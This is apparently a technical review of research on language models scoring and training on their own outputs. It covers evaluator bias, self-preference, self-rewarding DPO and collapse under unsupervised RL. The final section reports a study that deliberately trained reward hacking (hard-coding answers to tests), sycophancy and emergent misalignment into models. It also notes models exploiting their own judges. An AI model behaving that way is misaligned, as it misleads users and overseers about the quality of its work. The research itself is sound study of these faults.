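The evaluator's scores can diverge from quality within a single run, before any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revise each over five rounds. The same model acted as author and judge under different prompts, and the judge gave comments and scores from 1 to 10. They also hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities. Three annotators graded each version by the same criteria, and nobody graded two versions from the same run.

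GPT-3.5's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores stagnated and fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores improved in the later rounds, so the two diverged less.

Much of the inflation came from the conversation history, which showed the judge in the loop earlier versions of the essay. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan, He and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the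 same way. The experiment used old models and few essays, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to current evaluators.

In a training set, the gap between a draft scored 5 and a revision scored 8 may therefore partly be an artefact of the conversation. Context can also narrow the gap. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested eight models by having them score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that the text was a revision and had earlier received a low score. The note lowered the average score from seven of the models, by as much as 0.7 points. With a pass mark of 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the note didn't reduce the effect on the one text where the researchers tried it, and neither did asking for step-by-step analysis.

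### What a fresh context leaves in place

Rescoring each text in a fresh context, with no earlier scores in the prompt, is an easy but partial remedy. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, a review in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the review in a new session. Planted errors are also a weak test of shared blind spots, because the model didn't make them while writing.

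*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested genuine mistakes. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then checked their own answers in a fresh context and accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. A model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 78% to 93% of comparable ones of its own.

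Having the models answer the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers didn't help much either. Of the new answers, 79.0% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In a five-round revision loop, between 67% and 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and accepted. Reading a medical image may be an unusually hard case, since checking a finding can take the same skill as making it. Checking a factual claim in a report may be similarly hard if the evaluator can only consult its own memory.

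### Measuring self-preference

An evaluator can also favour a text because of who wrote it, whether or not the text contains an error. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may write better ones. Researchers therefore need an estimate of quality from another source.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three other models as a gold standard. If $\delta$ is the quality of the model's answer minus that of a rival's, and $b$ is the model's bias towards its own answer, their measure is

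$$\text{bias score} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\bigr]$$

The first term is how often the model picks its own answer, and the second is how often an unbiased judge would. For example, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons. Qwen's answers were better in 54.5% of comparisons by the gold standard, so its preference was no sign of bias.

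The bias score also depends on the quality gap. With $b = 0.5$, a model picks its own answer 62% of the time when the true rate is 50%, and 92% of the time when the true rate is 88%. The same bias therefore gives a score of 12 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

When Qwen models of different sizes compared their answers with Llama 70B's, the bias score was 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and only 2.1 for the 14-billion one. The smallest model's high score could come from random judging rather than strong self-preference. Its answers should nearly always lose to Llama's, but a judge that chose at random would give them half the wins, for a score of nearly 50. The gold standard is also imperfect, since it matched human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. Style seems to explain part of the bias, because the Llama 3.1 8B base model's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points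 after another model rewrote all the answers in one style.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested whether models favour their own answers over others of nearly equal quality. Two outside models scored answers from 20 models to 100 prompts, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each model picked its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted the rate at which it picked a given answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three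 showed no significant bias.

Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't also remove general preferences for a style, though Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the one counted, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent. Subtracting it corrects for indecision and position bias. If a model favors short answers and also writes them, the measure still counts that preference as self-preference.

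*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style as a factor by having ten models choose story elements from a list. Each model chose 20 of the 200 elements, thirty times over, and then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. That advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

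The researchers then labelled each selection for the judges as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, whether or not it was true, and the real source made no significant difference. In a second experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. Labels can bias an evaluator that shows no self-preference without them, so a pipeline should leave phrases such as "your previous draft" out of the evaluator's prompt. The result without labels is harder to apply to a writing pipeline, because the judges scored lists of story elements, which contain none of the wording that might lead a model to favour its own prose.

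More precise criteria don't remove the bias either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". Some judges were more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the answer was their own. On programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. On simple instructions the bias was much smaller and statistically significant for only two of twelve judges. The bias was also more severe when judges compared answers directly than when they scored them separately.

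### When the bias cancels

If self-preference adds the same amount $b$ to every text that the evaluator's own model wrote, it cancels within a pair of such texts:

$$(q_1 + b) - (q_2 + b) = q_1 - q_2$$

If a draft has quality 6 and its revision has quality 7, their scores differ by one point whether $b$ is 0 or 1. Most pairs in a pipeline's log consist of a draft and its revision, so self-preference threatens DPO on these pairs less than it may seem.

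The evaluator's bias toward the model's own texts doesn't cancel when the two texts have different authors. Suppose the evaluator overrates the model's texts by $b = 1$, and the log pairs a model's text of quality 7 with a person's text of quality 7.5. The evaluator scores them 8 and 7.5, so the better text becomes the rejected one. The same can happen if an operator adds answers from another model, or if a user rewrites a draft and the log records the rewrite as a revision. In SFT with a score threshold of 8, the model's own texts pass if their quality is at least 7, while human examples need a quality of at least 8.

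Even when both texts come from the same model, the evaluator's bias cancels only if it is equal for both. If the evaluator scores familiar phrasing higher, as the restyling experiment suggests, a revision that moves closer to the model's usual style gains points without being better. If a revision introduces a false claim that the evaluator can't detect, the recorded gap is also too large, by the number of points the revision should have lost for that claim.

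### Flaws that a model can't fix alone

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied such blind spots in pairs of texts from the same model. They took good answers to 500 difficult prompts and had Gemini 3 Flash insert an error, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised every flawed answer twice, once with simulated user feedback explaining the fix and once without. Feedback raised the share of successful repairs from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

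The evaluator test used only cases where revising with feedback had removed the error and revising without it had not. Each evaluator compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, and should have preferred the corrected one every time.

| Writer of both revisions | Cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the repaired version | The writer itself preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 67.6% |
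| Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 54.4% |

For Qwen, the default evaluator did 13 points better than self-judging. The gap reflects the advantage of a much stronger evaluator rather than self-preference, which should largely cancel because Qwen wrote both versions. For Gemini 3 Flash, moving to a stronger model from the same family brought almost no gain, perhaps because the errors left after Flash's own attempt were hard for both models to detect.

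Another comparison supports that explanation. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it preferred the repaired version in 87.7% of cases where Flash itself could fix the error without feedback, and in 72.2% of cases where Flash needed feedback. Some errors are probably harder for every model, so the difference may not come from weaknesses specific to Flash. Either way, a pipeline's evaluator is least reliable on the revisions from which the writer has most to learn.

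On real user conversations, the default evaluator preferred the version that had addressed the feedback only 54% of the time for Qwen and 34% for Gemini. These figures are less certain than those for the inserted errors, because another model call judged whether a revision had addressed the feedback, and it agreed well with human annotators on the inserted errors but poorly on the real conversations. The evaluator also tended to favour changes of style over corrections of content.

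### Changing the evaluator

The most direct way to reduce shared errors is to use an evaluator from another model family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. They measured a checker's gain as the share of right answers among those it accepts, minus the share among all answers. The lenient threshold in the earlier example, which raised the share of good texts from 60% to 82%, would have a gain of 22 points. Gains were largest when solver and checker came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself. Better solvers also accepted more of their own wrong answers.

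*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) also found an advantage in using a reviewer from another model family, in a smaller experiment where models wrote, reviewed and revised answers. A model reviewing its own work flagged the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. A reviewer from another family flagged fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. It needed 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. As the title implies, this may be due more to the other reviewer's greater capability than to its different family.

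Models from different families still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, but also that they overlap more between more accurate models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge from another vendor. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between models is not a valid check when they share an error. Disagreement between two evaluators is still a good reason to have a person read the texts.

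A stronger evaluator helps most when it is much stronger than the writer, as it was for Qwen3-8B. An operator whose writer is already a leading model may have nothing stronger to use, and a weaker evaluator from another family may miss the writer's errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't identify the errors in stronger models' solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both detected errors least often in Gemini's solutions, which suggests that those errors were simply hard to find.

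Changing how the evaluator judges may also help. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased models choose the better of two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, and the answer that won on most of the five was the winner. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. They say the original method scored each answer separately, so the reduction may come partly from the switch to direct comparison. That would be surprising, because Pombal and colleagues found direct comparison to be the most biased method. An operator should test the change before relying on it.

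### Adding outside evidence

A model's check of its own work is more useful when it adds information. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways to add information without changing the model, including looking up a source, recalculating a figure, comparing several attempts and following a checklist written by people. Each has the model examine a particular claim instead of giving another overall opinion.

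Jin and colleagues built such a check for their medical images. The model answers the question again without access to its original answer. If the two answers disagree, it writes a neutral question about the visible difference between them. A fresh call to the same model answers that question from the image alone, and the original answer is accepted only if this observation supports it. The method accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best alternative that judged without access to the proposed answer.

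A writing pipeline can do something similar. For the notice about the lift, one call could read only the notice and extract the date, the hours and the phone number, and a script could compare them with the request. The evaluator then doesn't have to judge whether the notice is "complete", and a shared assumption about what a notice normally contains can't hide a missing detail. This works only for details that can be checked against the request or a trusted source, and not for qualities such as whether an apology sounds sincere.

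User feedback can provide outside evidence on such questions. If a user complains that a letter ignores their main point, an evaluator that sees only the letters may still prefer the original. The operator can instead show the evaluator the complaint and ask whether the revision resolves it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used this method to identify successful repairs. For the inserted errors, where the feedback described the fix exactly, the evaluator's verdicts agreed well with human ones. Real complaints are vaguer, and some express only one person's taste. In the researchers' sample of real conversations, a model classified just under half of the complaints as ones that would apply to other users with the same request.

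## Repeated rounds of training on self-scored data

Once training has improved the writing model, an operator can collect new drafts from it, score them and train again. If the same model writes and scores the drafts, each round can help only to the extent that the model recognises good text more reliably than it writes it.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the average quality of the answers a model accepts minus the average quality of all its answers:

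$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[u(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u(y)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $u(y)$ is the true quality of an answer, and $p$ is the filtered distribution, which contains only answers the model itself accepts. Lu and colleagues' measure of a checker's gain is the same quantity when the checker is also the solver.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question and four are right. It checks them and accepts three right answers and two wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 60% are right, so the gap is 20 points, and a model that learned to reproduce the accepted answers perfectly would improve from 40% to 60%. If it had accepted two right answers and three wrong ones, the gap would be zero, and training would leave accuracy at 40% even though the check still rejected half the answers.

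Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models of several families and had each model check its own. On GSM8K, filtering answers by these checks didn't improve the smallest models' accuracy with almost any checking method. Larger models did improve, and with some methods the gain, as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute. On trivia questions the gain was below one point at every size tested, although the largest model answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact can't check it from memory either. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen2 72B solved 8.8%, and filtering raised that by 17 points, while smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing. An operator might therefore expect self-scored rounds to help more with faults visible in the text, such as a missing phone number, than with false claims.

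The gap also shrinks as a model trains on outputs it has scored itself. In Qwen 1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The models became more likely to solve a problem when given one or a few attempts but less likely when given many, so they had lost some rare correct solutions. For two of the models, part of the first round's gain came from learning the required answer format, which has little to do with judging answers well.

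Combining several checks by the same model can widen the gap a little. For Qwen2 7B, the best single method gave a gap of 4.7 points, and accepting only answers that passed all three methods gave 5.5.

### Sharpening

A model may still be capable of better answers than it typically gives. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines sharpening as any process that moves a model's probability towards the answers it rates highest. The rating can be a score from a written rubric or the probability the model gives to the text. Sharpening creates no information, but it lets the model produce good answers at the first attempt instead of only occasionally or after many attempts.

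Their proofs use the log-probability as the reward. Putting $r(y) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ into the formula from which DPO derives gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If a model assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three possible answers, one full round changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%. A second round, with rewards from the new model, changes them to 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%. If the first answer is right, accuracy rises from 60% to 94%. If the second is right, accuracy falls from 30% to 6%, and the model is more confident than before.

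Sharpening therefore helps only where the model already tends to rate better answers higher. Huang and colleagues found that this is often the case in reasoning tasks. Picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and fine-tuning on such picks also improved the models they trained.

The good answer also has to appear among the samples. The number of samples required grows with the average of one divided by the top answer's probability. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid this if it only samples from the starting model and reads its probabilities. An answer that the writer produces once in 50 drafts will rarely appear in a log with two drafts per request.

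### The self-rewarding experiment

Yuan and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2024 with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring. They made the scoring examples by having an earlier version of the model grade answers that people had already ranked, then keeping the grades that gave the same ranking.

Two rounds of DPO followed. In each, the current model wrote and scored four answers to every new prompt, and the researchers built max-min pairs from those answers. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. For the table, GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons and scored the MT-Bench answers out of 10.

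| Measure | Before DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Agreement with human rankings when scoring | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

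The final model beat Claude 2 and an early version of GPT-4 on this leaderboard. It did not improve on the AlpacaEval prompts that involved mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

Preference pairs were essential. When the researchers instead added 11,254 answers with a perfect self-score to the SFT data, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%. The model also improved much less without the scoring examples. It gave most answers a 4 and often broke the scoring format, which left only 541 usable pairs for the first round and 429 for the second.

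The win rates more than doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and this version of AlpacaEval doesn't correct for length. The researchers also compared answers themselves, for only 50 prompts and without knowing which model had written them, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's.

The experiment also had more outside help than its name implies. Human rankings shaped the first evaluator, Llama 2-Chat wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 helped decide when to stop each round of training. A pipeline that scores its drafts with an untrained evaluator lacks the human rankings, so its results could be closer to those of the version without scoring examples.

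The design also cannot show that a better evaluator caused the second round's gain. To test that, the first evaluator would also have to label the second round's answers for comparison. The evaluator's agreement with people rose by less than two points per round on a test set of 541 examples, and this rise could be due to chance. The second round also had more pairs and better answers to choose from, and either could explain its gain. The value of updating the evaluator is unproven here, as it is in Stranges and Yang's comparison of frozen and updated evaluators.

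### Repairing the evaluator

DPO on answers trains the evaluator only as a side effect, because the same weights generate and evaluate the answers. *Meta-Rewarding*, a 2024 successor, trains the evaluator directly. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model also judges its own judgements, which improves their agreement with the reference. Because the same model does this judging, an error it can't detect in an answer may also survive the second level.

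Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested whether two ways of ranking a pair of answers with a DPO-trained model agree. One uses the verdict the model writes when prompted as a judge, and the other uses DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\Delta(y)$. In a three-round experiment with Mistral 7B, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

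The disagreement was almost as common on pairs that the model had just trained on. DPO had fitted the implicit reward to the previous evaluator's labels, so much of this disagreement must be between the new evaluator and the old one. Either the new evaluator has improved and is rejecting bad old labels, or its judgments are unstable, and the disagreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Zhou and colleagues added a loss that reduces disagreement between the two preference judgments and ran DPO only on pairs where the judgments agreed. They also averaged the judge's output over two prompts and both answer orders, and corrected for length. They report a 14% improvement in length-controlled win rate, more than ordinary self-rewarding achieved.

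Zhang and colleagues have the model judge individual steps instead of whole solutions, because a single score for a long mathematical solution gives little information about where it went wrong. The model writes six candidates for the next step, compares every pair, and continues from the candidate that wins most often. The best and worst candidates form a DPO pair for that step. If all six tie, the search goes back one step.

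They compared this with ordinary self-rewarding on two Qwen2.5-Math models, over three rounds of DPO. The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model and method | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole answers | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole answers | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
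| 72B, single steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

The averages give equal weight to tests of very different sizes. AIME has only 30 problems and AMC has 40. For the 72B model, eight more correct answers on those two tests account for about four fifths of the gain from judging steps. The decline under ordinary self-rewarding is three problems on the same tests. The 7B model's results on MATH, a much larger test, are better evidence. Its accuracy there rose by 3.8 points with step judgements and by 1.2 points with whole-answer scores.

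This evaluator's initial training also relied on other models. A separate reward model, trained on a public set of labelled reasoning steps, selected the first pairs of steps. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model than the one being trained, then wrote verdicts and explanations for them, and the researchers kept those on which o1 and the reward model agreed. Later rounds used only the model's own verdicts, but it had learned to give them from o1's examples.

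### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a mathematical account of why repeated rounds succeed. Their reward is the model's log-probability for an answer, not a score against a rubric. In each round, the model samples pairs of answers and learns to widen the difference in probability between them, using the previous round's model as the reference.

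The proof needs three assumptions. The ideal result of each round must be one that the model is able to represent. The model must always give its favourite answer at least some minimum probability $c$, for every prompt and in every round. And the favourite must lead the runner-up by a log-probability margin of at least $\gamma$. With $n$ pairs per round and $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is then at most about

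$$\frac{A+B}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\bigl(1+(nc)^{1/2}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\kappa_0$ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting model's probability for its favourite answer, so it is large for an unsure model. The term $B$ shrinks exponentially as rounds are added, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start.

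Any number of further rounds can at most halve the bound. The minimum $c$ covers the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. This means $B$ is never larger than $A$, which stays the same. Fu and colleagues also cite the self-rewarding experiment as an example of fast early gains followed by a plateau, but its two rounds raised the win rate by nearly equal amounts, 5.4 and 5.1 points.

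For ordinary texts, the bound is also very loose. If every token of a 40-token notice has probability 0.8, the whole notice has probability about 1 in 7,500. With $c$ set to that value, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the bound drops below 100% only with about three million pairs per round.

More fundamentally, the guarantee doesn't require the model's most probable answer to be correct, so a model that moves from 60% to 99% confidence in a wrong answer still satisfies it. The proof also doesn't cover rubric scores, which can rank an improbable text above a probable one.

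### When confidence is the reward

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (March 2026) tested what happens when such training continues. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means nobody supplies the right answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five different rewards, all computed from the model's own outputs or probabilities.

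One method rewarded answers that matched the majority of the model's own attempts. At first, this worked as well as training with the correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems fell. The researchers varied the temperature, batch size, number of attempts and penalty for drifting from the starting model. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the problems.

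The way training failed depended on the reward:

- **Gradual decline.** The majority reward, and one for next-token probabilities far from uniform, lost accuracy slowly.
- **Very short answers.** Rewarding the probability of the whole text favours brevity, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. At 0.9 per token, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and a hundred tokens 0.00003.
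- **Repetition.** Rewards averaged over tokens remove that penalty on length, but the model can raise the average by repeating phrases that are easy to predict.

The mathematics of the majority reward resembles that of sharpening. If the majority answer has probability $q$, a fully completed update raises it to

$$q' = \frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - q}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts with a probability of 40% rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% in three updates, whether or not it is correct. When He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train the model separately on each of 25 problems, the correctness of its answer changed in only three cases. In the other 22, training raised the probability of the answer the model already favored.

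These results don't contradict the guarantee by Fu and colleagues. Both papers find that the model concentrates on its own preferred answers. Success in the theory means this concentration, but the experiment also measured accuracy, which fell.

Training for 600 steps caused collapse with 512 or more problems, but not with 32 or 128. Scores on other problems rose even when almost all the majority answers in a set of 32 were wrong. Correct labels can't explain that gain, which may come from more consistent formatting or from greater confidence on problems where the model's first preference was right.

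He and colleagues explicitly leave rubric-based self-rewarding out of their analysis, and a few rounds of DPO on several thousand pairs involve much less optimisation than their longest runs. The 1,000-step limit therefore does not indicate when a writing pipeline would fail. In their final experiment, which is closer to self-scoring, the model had to combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, then judge whether its own solutions were correct. The judgements became less accurate around step 200 as the model exploited their weaknesses, but they then recovered, and true performance continued to rise. An instruction-tuned version of the model succeeded with either of two judging prompts, but the base version succeeded with only one. Checking a sum is much easier than finding it, but judging whether an essay is persuasive is rarely much easier than writing a persuasive one.

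### Model collapse

Repeated training can also damage a model when there is no reward to exploit. Models that train on model-written text round after round can lose the rarer kinds of text, a decline called model collapse. Suppose 1% of a model's letters have an unusual but effective opening. A sample of 100 letters will contain no such opening 37% of the time. A model that matched such a sample exactly would never write that opening, so later rounds could not bring it back. Real models generalise beyond their training examples, so the loss is more gradual.

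A self-scoring filter speeds up the loss of variety if it rejects good texts because they are unusual. Song and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the fall in variety in their experiments, because a model may fail to recognise its own rare correct answers. Stylistic traits that the evaluator favours can also grow over the same rounds.

Outside verification helps because its verdicts don't change with the model. A unit test that rejects a wrong program in the first round will still reject it in the fifth, whereas an evaluator that shares the generating model's weights can drift as that model is trained. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals they use, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. Demonstrated improvements broadly follow that order.

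However, reliable verdicts are not enough. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin in which reinforcement learning on code first raised the success rate and then lowered it, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward came from actually checking each program. A filter also can't restore a kind of text that the model has stopped writing. That requires examples from elsewhere, such as the human translations that ReST kept in its training data.

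### Labels from an interpreter

An outside source can supply the right answer as well as accept or reject what the model wrote. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, tested this with Qwen3-4B and Lua, a small programming language. The model wrote programs and predicted each one's output four times. If any prediction was wrong, the program went into the training pool, labelled with the output the Lua interpreter had produced, so no answers came from a person or a stronger model.

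Each round added twice as many programs as the one before, for totals of 300, 900 and 2,100. After each round, Schröder trained a new adapter, a small set of additional weights, from scratch on all the programs collected so far. He ran four independent repetitions of the experiment, and the final test was a new exam of 2,340 programs. Except in the last row, the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

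| Model | Correct on the new exam |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.3% |
| Untrained, majority of four attempts | 8.1% |
| After round 1 (300 programs) | 8.7% |
| After round 2 (900 programs) | 13.8% |
| After round 3 (2,100 programs) | 16.7% |
| Trained once on 900 programs from the untrained model | 12.4% |
| Trained once on 2,100 programs from the untrained model | 14.6% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | at least 47.3% |

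Taking the majority of the untrained model's answers gave no improvement, so there was no sign that training it towards its most common answers would have helped. Training on the interpreter's outputs doubled accuracy. The model could learn from these outputs even for programs it never predicted correctly, where filtering its own answers would have left nothing to train on. In earlier versions of the experiment, Schröder instead rewarded the model's own successful attempts, and its exam results barely changed.

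The evidence for repeating the rounds is weaker. Training once on 2,100 programs that the untrained model had proposed gave 14.6%. Training for three rounds gave a result 2.1 points higher (95% interval −0.2 to 4.6), but used 57% more training steps. Most of the benefit seems to come from having more correctly labelled problems, whichever version of the model proposed them.

The first round of training raised the number of correct answers on an earlier exam from 12 to between 92 and 131 out of 889. That exam contained only programs that the untrained model had failed during selection, and much of the apparent gain was regression to the mean. On the new exam, the same round produced no gain, so the experiment missed the success criteria that Schröder had registered for it.

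The trained model also performed far worse than the untrained one did when writing out its reasoning. Training improved the model's direct answers but did not take it beyond what it could already work out. A letter has no interpreter, but a user's corrected version can serve a similar purpose because it supplies a good text for a request on which every draft failed.

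## Changes in behaviour that the scores do not show

An evaluator scores only the qualities its criteria mention. Suppose a user asks for a letter complaining that their landlord owes them 90 days' notice, but the attached lease says 30. A writer that repeats the user's mistake can still produce a complete, clear and firm letter, and an evaluator that checks completeness, clarity and tone will pass it. If the training data contain many such letters, the model may become more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users who are wrong, while its scores stay level or rise. This differs from score inflation, in which the evaluator misjudges its own criteria, because here the evaluator can apply every criterion correctly and still miss the change.

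### Four planted faults

To find out whether self-training strengthens such traits, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first trained faults into open models on purpose. The two researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They used seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B. There were four faults:

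- **Reward hacking:** exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests.
- **Emergent misalignment:** giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on one narrow kind of bad example, in this case risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation:** rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

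Africa and Mani then had each faulty model answer new prompts and fine-tuned it on its own answers, which they turned into SFT targets in five ways. Self-confidence kept the answer with the highest average log-probability out of three. Diverse decoding generated three answers with different sampling procedures and used a separate ranking model to choose one. Multi-view kept an answer only if it agreed with the model's answer in another format. Self-refinement had the model review its draft and used the improved version as the target for the original prompt, as a write-and-revise pipeline would. Self-rewarding had the model score its answer from 0 to 5.

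In this version of self-rewarding, the model wrote one answer per prompt, and every answer went into the training set, whatever its score, with a tag such as "[Score: 4]" in front. The results therefore aren't evidence about using a score threshold, or about the preference pairs that Yuan and colleagues built from self-scores.

The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In the unscored self-training control, the model trained on one answer per prompt, with no scoring, selection or revision.

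| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before self-training | 76.1% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 77.6% |
| Unscored self-training | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
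| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |

Africa and Mani also tested two methods, ACT and BCT, that train a model to treat a prompt containing a misleading cue like the same prompt without it. These had larger effects, cutting reward hacking by about 50 points and raising sycophancy by 18.8 and 10.0 points.
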